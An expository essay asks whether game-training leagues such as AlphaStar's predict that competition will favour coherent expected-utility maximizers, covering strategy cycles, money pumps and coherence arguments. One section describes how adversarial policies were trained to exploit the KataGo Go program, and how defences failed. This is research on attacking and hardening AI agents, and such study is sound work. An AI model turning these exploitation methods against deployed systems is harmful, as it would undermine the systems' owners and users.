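# Whether game-playing leagues tell us anything about coherence in real-world AI competition

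## Leagues, strategy cycles and coherent agents

In machine learning, a league is a population of agents that train by playing one another, with opponents assigned by a matchmaking rule. Researchers build leagues because an agent that trains only against itself can keep changing its strategy without getting better overall. It learns to beat its current strategy, then to beat the new one, and can eventually return to the strategy it started with. These strategies form a strategy cycle, in which each one beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example.

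AI systems also compete outside games, in markets and conflicts, where an agent that does badly may lose its customers, its owner's money or worse. It is unclear whether leagues show what kind of agent that competition produces, and people could draw two opposite lessons from them.

What might be called the specialist lesson is that competition keeps exploitable agents in circulation. In a strategy cycle, no strategy can drive out all the others. Paper does well while others play rock, but its success makes room for scissors. The survivors are specialists, which do very well against particular opponents and poorly against others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case. Its algorithm trains each agent further against the opponents it already beats or ties. If every agent has some weakness that only one particular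 counter can exploit, the algorithm keeps producing these narrow counters in large numbers.

The maximizer lesson is that competition produces robust agents that seem to pursue one consistent goal. Omohundro (2009) gave an early version in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on how powerful AI systems would behave. Omohundro argued that rivals in an economy have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and that competing species do much the same to one another, so both processes push agents toward rational behaviour. Levine (2026) gives a recent version in *Math for AI safety*. An agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer. Levine suggests that, over time, competition may therefore select for agents that an observer can model as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way.

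### What happens inside a league

League training starts with one or a few agents. A matchmaking rule picks two to play each other, and a learning algorithm then adjusts at least one of them toward whatever would have won more often. From time to time, the developers freeze a copy of a learning agent and keep it in the population so that later agents still face old strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes a league as a growing and diverse set of agents that can play against each other. The kind of agents a league produces depends on its selection rule, which determines which agents someone keeps, copies or funds. In a league, that rule is a score, typically the share of games an agent wins against the opponents it is matched with. DeepMind used the best-known league to train *AlphaStar* (2019), a StarCraft II program that ranked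 above 99.8% of active players.

### Rock-paper-scissors as arithmetic

A payoff matrix lists a player's payoff for each combination of moves. The usual scoring, which *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) also uses, is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The entries below are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
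| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player's payoff is always the same number with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game. A whole league can be written in the same format, with trained agents in place of moves. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) treats the AlphaStar league as a zero-sum matrix with 888 rows and 888 columns. The matrix for rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, which *Pick Your Battles* (2021) defines as meaning that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first does not necessarily beat the third. Such a matrix may have no best row.

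A player can do better than commit to one row by using a mixed strategy, which picks among strategies at random with set probabilities. One mixed strategy in this game plays each move a third of the time. Against it, rock earns (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = 0 on average, and paper and scissors also earn 0. If both players use this mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own.

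Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins a point every round. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* gives an example in which a player's record shows 20% rock, 30% paper and 50% scissors. Against that record, rock earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per round, scissors earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and paper loses 0.3, so the best response is rock and the exploitability is 0.2. Language models also have exploitable biases. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two experiments, by Silva and by Vidler and Walsh, in which models playing rock-paper-scissors could favour some moves over others instead of playing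 all three equally, as the equilibrium requires.

A player who is hard to exploit gives up chances to exploit others. The equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors ties on average with every opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every round to a player who always plays paper. Balduzzi and colleagues note that, in games generally, the equilibrium mixture guarantees a tie, but a player who wants more than that has to find out what the opponent is doing and respond to it.

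They also treat the equilibrium as a mixture of agents, which stands in for the "best agent" when none exists. This matters for the two lessons because equal thirds can describe either a single agent that randomizes or a population split equally among members that always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. Someone who draws an opponent blindly from that population faces the same odds as against the randomizer and cannot gain on average. But each member loses a full point per round to an opponent who knows which move it plays. Readers may therefore see the equilibrium as one robust agent or as three specialists, depending on which interpretation they have in mind.

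### Coherent preferences and the money pump

An expected-utility maximizer values outcomes using one consistent utility function and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose it values outcome A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. A gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent takes the gamble over a guaranteed B. If the chance of A drops to 50%, the gamble is worth 5 and the agent takes B.

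Coherence means having preferences and beliefs that fit the axioms of expected-utility theory. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical version, the preferences are over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Levine sets out the four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out preference cycles. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change only slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, not change the agent's preference between them. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, whether or not it calculates expected utility.

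No utility function fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Such an agent is also vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose it starts with A and 12 units of money, and is willing to pay 1 unit for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays 1 unit each time. It now holds A again but has 9 units left, and after three more rounds it has A and no money.

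Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955. Their example, which Gustafsson (2022) retells in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how a sensible agent might come to have cyclic preferences. A job candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate would not drop one rank for an extra $500, but would drop two for an extra $1,000. In Gustafsson's telling, a dean who charges $20 for each change of contract collects $60 each time the candidate goes through all three contracts and returns to the first.

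An agent can escape the money pump in the earlier example by looking ahead. If it knows that three offers are coming, it can see that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 3 units less. It would rather have C, so it buys C for 1 unit and stops. Gustafsson accepts this but reorders the offers so that an agent that looks ahead still pays for nothing. The trader first asks for 1 unit to end the trading at once, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for free, and if it refuses that too, C for free. The agent knows it would take C at the last step, and therefore B at the step before, so its choice at the start is between B and A at a cost of 1 unit. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays 1 unit to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

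Coherence arguments generalize from cases like these. They hold that an agent whose choices no utility function can represent is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that some other strategy outperforms whatever the opponents do. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* rejects this claim. Even if the claim is right, a possible loss does not by itself change an agent. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace lists further conditions: the agent must be able to detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to matter, the loss must move the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. An outside party with power over the agent, such as its developer, could make the change instead. Grace concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but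 that it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Omohundro had already conceded part of this, since economies and evolution put pressure only on the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected full rationality to come instead from an AI system that examines its own design and removes weaknesses before anyone else finds them.

### The analogy as an argument

Spelled out, the step from leagues to AI systems in the world goes like this, with (a) for the specialist lesson and (b) for the maximizer lesson:

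1. A league's selection rule keeps agents for their results against other agents. In games with strategy cycles it keeps (a) specialists, each of which some opponent can exploit, or (b) generalists, which do well against a wide range of opponents and have low exploitability.
2. Markets and conflicts have a selection rule of the same kind: owners, customers and funders keep the AI systems that do well against rivals, and the rivals adapt.
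3. So competition outside games will keep the same kind of agent that leagues keep.
4. An agent with incoherent preferences is open to loss in the same way as an exploitable strategy, so selection treats the two alike.
5. So competition outside games will (a) leave incoherent specialists in circulation, or (b) favour coherent expected-utility maximizers.

Experiments on leagues can settle premise 1, at least for particular games. The likeness that premise 2 draws between leagues and deployed competition has some support from researchers who study groups of AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training toward an objective as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, and adds that interaction with other adaptive agents could strengthen such pressures, especially where agents need to cooperate or compete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) imagines a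 market with two types of agent, in which the first works best with its own kind and the second does well against the first, perhaps by strategic exploitation. Which type a firm should deploy then depends on what other firms have deployed, much as the value of playing paper in rock-paper-scissors depends on how many opponents play rock. The paper says economists have yet to answer how competition shapes the agents that firms train and deploy.

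Premise 4 introduces coherence. Without it, the argument would only be about which agents beat which others, and one could accept that leagues produce robust generalists without concluding anything about any agent's preferences.

The analogy also depends on four features of leagues. One is that their payoffs are zero-sum, so beating a rival is the same as earning more, and a single number can both score an agent and measure its weakness.

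The rules also stay fixed, so a strategy that is safe today will be safe tomorrow. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which reports a tournament among six language models, used a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Doubling the stakes whenever rock meets scissors would produce that equilibrium. Playing each move a third of the time, which can't be exploited under the standard scoring, would then lose an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

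Rematches are easy to arrange. Balduzzi and colleagues could run 1,000 games of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide coins among several areas, to compare training methods. A losing agent in a league returns for the next game, so its opponents can exploit the same weakness repeatedly, and the learning algorithm has just as many chances to fix it.

Finally, a designer picks the opponents in a league. Besides main agents that tried to beat everyone, DeepMind's league included exploiter agents, which were meant to expose the main agents' flaws rather than to maximize their own win rate against all players. The maximizer lesson starts from the main agents' robustness, but DeepMind had chosen the league's population to produce that robustness.

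## How training leagues produce strategy cycles and reduce them

DeepMind put exploiters into AlphaStar's league because simpler ways of training an agent against copies of itself can leave it cycling through the same strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that we can follow the cycle move by move and see what changes when an agent has to face old opponents as well as new ones.

### Training against the latest version and against the whole record

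In naive self-play, an agent trains only against its own latest version. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts by always playing rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version wins every round against the previous one, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would think the agent was steadily improving.

In fictitious self-play, each new agent trains against a uniform mixture of all earlier agents. If the earlier agents are one rock player and two paper players, rock earns (0 − 2)/3 = −2/3 per round, paper earns (1 − 0)/3 = 1/3 and scissors earns (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The table below starts from a single rock player. When two moves tie for best, the new agent plays the one its predecessor did not.

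| Agents in the record | Rock, paper and scissors players | Next agent plays | Its winnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | Paper | 1/9 |

The last column shows the exploitability of the whole record. Under this tie rule it is always 1 divided by the number of agents, so it falls to a hundredth of a point after a hundred agents. Each new agent shifts the average only slightly, and by less each time, whereas in naive self-play the target changes completely at every step.

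The new agents keep cycling through paper, scissors and rock, soon in runs of three, for as long as training lasts, while the mixture settles at one third of each. So for this method, in this game, the equilibrium is a population of specialists. The method can produce a robust individual agent only if the game contains a single strategy that copes with many different opponents. StarCraft II offers something like that, since a player can scout what the opponent is building and respond to it.

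### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races, which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar for this game. Every agent began as a neural network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then trained it to win, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

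Twelve agents learned at the same time: three main agents (one per race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players, counting frozen copies.

With that many opponents, plain fictitious self-play wastes games on players that the agent already beats nearly every time. DeepMind therefore used prioritized fictitious self-play, which favours the opponents that cause trouble. A learning agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

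f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. The default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number that controls how sharply the matchmaking concentrates on hard opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets a weight of 0.

Suppose an agent beats 899 of 900 frozen players 95% of the time and always loses to the last one. If it draws opponents uniformly, it meets that player once in 900 games on average, and fixing the weakness would raise its average win rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The prioritized rule with p = 2 weights each opponent by the square of the agent's loss rate against it, so the problem player gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets 0.05² = 0.0025. The agent then plays about 31% of its games against the problem player, since 1/(1 + 899 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.31. Vinyals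 and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximizing an agent's result against its worst opponent, instead of its average result. They chose it because, in a game with many strategy cycles, a policy with a high average can be easy to exploit.

Playing only the hardest opponents also has a drawback, because an agent learns little from games it has no chance of winning. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, DeepMind used a second weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), which peaks for evenly matched opponents.

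The main agents played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% in prioritized matches against all past players. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against old main agents that the current agent had forgotten how to beat. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

Main exploiters trained only against main agents. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, DeepMind froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the network trained to imitate humans. League exploiters trained against all past players to find weaknesses shared by the entire league. DeepMind reset a league exploiter with a probability of 25% after freezing a copy of it, and never reset the main agents.

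Exploiters are specialists by design. Vinyals and colleagues note that the strategies exploiters find may be easy to exploit. Nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, but DeepMind entered only the main agents in matches against humans. The specialist lesson, if drawn from the league's membership, would therefore depend on DeepMind's design choices, just as the maximizer lesson does.

DeepMind reran the training without some of the ingredients to see what each contributed. These runs used a single map, one race on both sides and fewer steps. The table below gives the main agents' Elo ratings, and the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The last column gives relative population performance, which compares two leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture of agents. A higher value means the league can exploit others without being very exploitable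 itself.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters added | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters added as well | 1824 | 62% |

By DeepMind's rating model, the 284-point gap between the top and bottom rows means that the higher-rated side would win about three games in four. So the specialists made the generalists better, even though no one would have chosen the specialists to compete.

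DeepMind also compared matchmaking rules in leagues that had only main agents. Naive self-play reached an Elo of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of an equal mix of self-play and prioritized matches. But each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for naive self-play and 71% for the mix. An agent can therefore look nearly as strong as another on a fixed set of test opponents while forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. Uniform fictitious self-play forgot little, with a lowest win rate of about 70%, but its Elo was only 1143. Prioritized matches without self-play reached an Elo of 1273.

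In the full league, nearly all the cycles found among Protoss agents included an exploiter. DeepMind counted every cycle of three Protoss agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted only of main agents. The large number of exploiters explains some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Even if only one player in ten had been a main agent, about one trio in a thousand would have consisted only of main agents, but only roughly one cycle in 15,000 did. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the league's equilibrium mixture put little weight on old players.

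Vinyals and colleagues also report that main exploiters did worse as training went on, which they take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues reimplemented the league for *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses, perhaps because searching the whole space of strategies rarely succeeds against a strong opponent. If so, the main agents could still have had weaknesses. In the replays DeepMind released, Huang and colleagues found high-ranked humans easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive buildings. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to check the league's robustness.

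AlphaStar earned its high ranking among human players under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Huang and colleagues did test their own agent under repeated play. In training, they gave each exploiter a particular strategy to pursue, either one that already worked well for the main agent or one that the main agent had barely explored, and they rewarded agents for scouting. The resulting agent performed strongly but still lost often, winning 35 of 65 games against four professionals, three of whom played it 20 times each.

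### The spinning-top hypothesis

In AlphaStar's league, the main agents formed something close to a ranking, while the exploiters beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy have a similar structure. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents the amount of cycling among strategies at that skill level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and widest at middling skill, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again toward the best play.

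Layered games make the idea exact. A game has k layers if its strategies can be divided into k groups such that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The layers must also grow in size from the top down to a widest layer and shrink after that. For instance, rock-paper-scissors with one added strategy that beats all three and another that loses to everything has three layers, containing one, three and one strategies. Every cycle lies within a single layer. Any finite game fits the definition if all its strategies are put in one layer, as in plain rock-paper-scissors, so the hypothesis is informative only when a game has many layers.

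This structure would explain why training against a varied population works. In the five-strategy game, naive self-play can cycle forever through rock, paper and scissors in the middle layer. If the population contains all three, only the strategy above them beats every member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this. The structure also implies that a population must be large enough to cover the widest layer it passes through, but can be smaller near the top.

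Their best-known theorem is about the wide middle. It covers games in which each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while either of them can still win. For any pattern of wins and losses among about 2^n strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce it. The proof gives each strategy an identification number, which it spells out in its opening moves. Each player reads the other's number, looks up who is supposed to win, and plays to produce that result, losing on purpose if necessary. The pattern can therefore be a single cycle through all the strategies, in which each one beats the next.

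Go players can send long messages of this kind. Each player can fill its own half of the board with 180 stones in any order, and the choice of order carries at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a strategy cycle of length at least 2^1000. Tic-tac-toe allows only 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues admit that people are unlikely to play this way, trying neither to win nor to lose. The theorem doesn't show that cycles shrink as players improve.

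Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games: Hex and two sizes each of Go and Quoridor (all on boards no larger than 4×4), tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. For each of the eight board games, they generated up to 2,000 search programs, varying how far each looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They played the programs against each other and sorted them by Nash clustering, which groups the strategies in the game's equilibrium mixture as the first cluster, removes them, and repeats the process on the remaining strategies. All nine games had small clusters at the top and bottom and larger ones between. When the researchers ran a simple learning method on the results, small populations got stuck in cycles, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategies.

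The StarCraft II result is weaker evidence than the others, as Czarnecki and colleagues point out. Its roughly 900 strategies are the players from AlphaStar's league, where later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which never adapted in response. The bottom of the spinning-top shape therefore partly reflects the order of training. The cycles appeared as DeepMind added exploiters.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They drew on over a billion recorded online games and found that cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and rarer on either side. However, they treated all players within a rating band as a single strategy, so the data can't show whether three particular players of similar strength beat each other in a circle. Where two bands had no recorded games, they filled in the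 result that the ratings predicted, and those predictions contain no cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewest players, so the method may account for some of the drop in cycles at those ratings.

In the published reviews of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, one reviewer argued that the theorem on long cycles seems to apply to almost any game with several moves, even one with random payoffs, so it can't explain what makes games interesting. The reviewer also suspected that random tables of winners would produce a similar bulge, and asked for a test on random games. Another reviewer questioned the lower half of the top, since nobody builds agents to lose.

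The first of these reviewers also raised the objection that matters most for AI competition. Czarnecki and colleagues had concluded that some games from classical game theory pose challenges that may be irrelevant to AI for real-world games. The reviewer had always assumed that board games were simplified models of real strategic interaction, and that game theory studied bargaining and social dilemmas more directly. If board games have an unusual structure, methods that succeed in them may not carry over to real strategic interaction.

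### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a hard test for the claim that cycles fade with skill, because the best programs are so far ahead of people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query the network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

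The earliest attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Trained on 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. They named this the cyclic attack after the ring's shape, and the name is unrelated to strategy cycles.

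KataGo searches through possible continuations before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the attack still won 72% of games.

The attackers are bad at Go and lose to amateurs. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, who calls himself a weak amateur, beat the ring attacker. This completes a strategy cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The attack also worked against other programs, though often less well. Without retraining, it won about 3.5% of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which is still remarkable for a player that loses to weak amateurs. A human expert also learned the attack and used it to beat Leela Zero.

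Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that play becomes more transitive with skill. Under the strict layered definition, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it, so no cycle can cross layers. KataGo would therefore have to share a layer with both the attacker and the amateurs it easily beats.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that KataGo isn't near the top. Its rating reflects results against ordinary opponents, while the narrow tip represents equilibrium play, which nobody has computed for Go. That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to use, because an observer can't tell from a program's win rate how close it is to the top, and can always say after a successful exploit that it wasn't close enough. The original experiments were also unlikely to reveal attackers of this kind, because Czarnecki and colleagues sampled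 general search programs and trained none of them to beat a particular opponent.

Training KataGo against the ring attack has not removed the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced one of them in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions that resembled the ring attack. The original attacker won no games against the defended program, but further training raised its win rate to 92%, using only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Even with 65,536 visits per move, the May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56% of its games to a ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits per move.

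Their next defence is the closest to a league. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo could beat all of the earlier attackers with a little search. But the last attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the final KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained separately from an early checkpoint with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits. Almost all of these attacks were variations on the ring. People find no variation harder than another, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

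This bears on premise 1. KataGo and its attackers each learned to beat their earlier opponents, which is the same sign of progress that DeepMind looked for in AlphaStar. A league can remove cycles among the strategies in its record and still leave the agent vulnerable to an easily found strategy missing from that record. The experiment doesn't show that a better league would fail. Each attacker in the nine rounds started from the previous one, so the attacks had little variety, and Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of the main things missing.

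For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. The new program played at a professional level, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, estimates that it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The ring attack beat it too, so they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Games against opponents with the same strengths and blind spots may never expose an agent's misjudgement of rings.

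*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the defences did make attacks harder to find, and that these attacks took more computing power than attacks on the original KataGo. Stopping any one fixed attack was quick and easy. So how exploitable such a program is in practice depends on whether anyone keeps looking for new attacks and how fast its developers respond. The peer-reviewed conference paper that Tseng and colleagues published in 2025 again concludes that none of the defences withstand attackers that adapt to them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training robust agents, still cites the win rate above 97% as evidence that agents trained to compete with others are open to attack.

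### A fixed game with a top

The spinning-top hypothesis assumes a two-player zero-sum game whose strategies can be sorted using a single table of payoffs. Czarnecki and colleagues also chose games that people play for enjoyment, in which practice improves results and the strongest players win mostly on skill. Markets and wars don't necessarily reward practice and skill in this way.

Even with fixed rules, a game's cycles may not shrink among the strongest strategies. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide coins among several areas, Czarnecki and colleagues found that clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger. Because the areas are interchangeable, an opponent can exploit a player who favours some over others, so good players have to mix more and more ways of dividing the coins. In the Disc game, another artificial game, cycling continued at every population size they tried. Firms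 and armies often divide a limited budget across several fronts, which looks more like Blotto than like chess.

The layers also depend on the payoff table. If the rules change, the strategies have to be sorted again, and one from the top layer may end up in any layer. DeepMind faced a mild version of this problem when StarCraft II's publisher changed the set of maps for ranked play a few weeks before AlphaStar's matches against the public. Rather than retrain its agents, DeepMind had them play only on the four of the seven current maps that had also been in the old set.

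## Why strategy cycles are not incoherent preferences

Strategy cycles can persist among very strong players, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but this does not mean that competition tolerates incoherent agents. A strategy cycle is a pattern in the results when different players meet. Cyclic preferences are a form of incoherence within a single agent, and neither kind of cycle implies the other.

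### Three coherent players in a cycle

Suppose three players of rock-paper-scissors care only about the usual score and differ only in what they expect from opponents. The first expects scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. That player therefore expects rock to earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, scissors to earn 0 and paper to lose 0.4, and so always plays rock. The second expects 60% rock and always plays paper, and the third expects 60% paper and always plays scissors. Each maximizes expected utility given its beliefs, yet when they play each other they form a perfect strategy cycle, in which the second always beats the first, the third always beats the second, and the first always beats the third.

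A cycle among strategies doesn't make any one player's ranking cyclic. Once we fix what a player believes about its opponent, every strategy has a single expected payoff, and ranking strategies by expected payoff can't produce a cycle. A player who expects mostly scissors ranks rock above scissors and scissors above paper, even though paper beats rock. The ranking changes if the belief changes, but that isn't incoherent either, because playing paper against someone who will probably play rock is a different gamble from playing paper against someone who will probably play scissors.

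A strategy cycle does produce cyclic preferences in someone who chooses each strategy only because it beats the current one. Suppose a developer with a program that always plays rock pays 1 unit to replace it with a paper program, another to replace that with a scissors program, and a third to get back to rock. This is the same money pump without a trader. Naive self-play follows the same rule and uses extra training time as a result. But the cycle comes from the rule for choosing programs, and each program may itself be coherent. The rule isn't always wasteful, either. If the developer's actual opponent had switched moves each time to counter the current program, every replacement might have been worth its price.

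### Coherence and exploitability in one game

Coherence and exploitability can be combined in all four ways, even in rock-paper-scissors.

| | Not exploitable in the game | Exploitable in the game |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Wants to win, expects all three moves equally often, and rolls a die | Wants to win, wrongly expects mostly scissors, and always plays rock |
| **Incoherent** | Would rather win with rock than with paper, with paper than with scissors, and with scissors than with rock, but rolls a die | Has the same circular tastes, and always plays rock |

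The coherent player who rolls a die expects every move to earn 0, so letting the die decide is as good as any other choice. The incoherent player has a real weakness, because a trader who could change how it won might charge it for each change until it was back to its original way of winning, having paid for every step. But an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has no move that offers such a change, and the scoreboard doesn't record how a player would have preferred to win.

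A league that selects on score therefore treats both die-rollers alike, and both rock players alike. It selects against exploitable play but does not favor either row over the other. So premise 4 of the analogy, that selection treats incoherent preferences and exploitable strategies alike, is false for this game. The premise is more plausible for a longer game in which incoherence can affect play. A StarCraft II agent that kept abandoning one plan for another and then returning to the first would waste resources, lose games and score lower. Even there, the league would penalize only incoherence that led to losses.

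Competition can correct the coherent rock player's beliefs without changing its preferences. Suppose the player is 99% sure of its original belief, but gives a 1% chance to an opponent who always plays paper. After it loses two rounds to paper, that 1% rises to about 20% by Bayes' rule. Scissors now has an expected payoff of about 0.20, against 0.12 for rock, so the player switches to scissors. A player with no doubt about its original belief would keep playing rock and losing, and would still be coherent.

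### Would rivals enforce coherence?

Omohundro's argument that rivals will take money from irrational agents doesn't depend on leagues. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument in two main steps: agents that violate any axiom of expected-utility theory are vulnerable to a money pump, and people will put so much work into advanced AI systems that none will remain vulnerable. Together, these steps would imply that such systems behave as if they maximized expected utility, but Bales rejects both.

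One gap concerns continuity, the axiom that rules out abrupt reversals in preference when probabilities change slightly. Suppose an agent finds some outcome so terrible that it will pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01%, or smaller. This violates continuity, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no more successful money pump in the literature against violations of continuity.

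Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is more contentious. An agent might have no preference between a job in Oslo and one in Lima, and still have none when the Oslo job comes with an extra $100. An indifferent agent would choose Oslo once the $100 was added, so this agent isn't indifferent. No utility function can represent its preferences, because the function would have to give Lima the same value as Oslo both with and without the $100. A trader could try to exploit this by offering to swap Oslo with the $100 for Lima, and then Lima for Oslo without the $100. The agent has no preference against either swap, and if it accepts both, it loses $100.

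Thornley, whose work Bales cites, denies that this forces an advanced AI system to have complete preferences. The agent can follow a policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Oslo with the $100, it declines plain Oslo and keeps Lima. This policy lets it keep its incomplete preferences without losing money or ever having to choose against them. The theorems don't show that the agent must have complete preferences either. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't address what an agent loses by violating the axioms. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed for his own purpose, which is to predict what AI systems will do rather than how they decide.

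Even where a money pump exists, an agent loses nothing until someone uses it. Bales points out that the exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade, and competition among traders might limit what each could charge. People usually exploit one another through fraud, threats, economic power or better information, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of these. Developers who want a trading system to lose less money might do better to teach it about the stock market than to make its preferences coherent.

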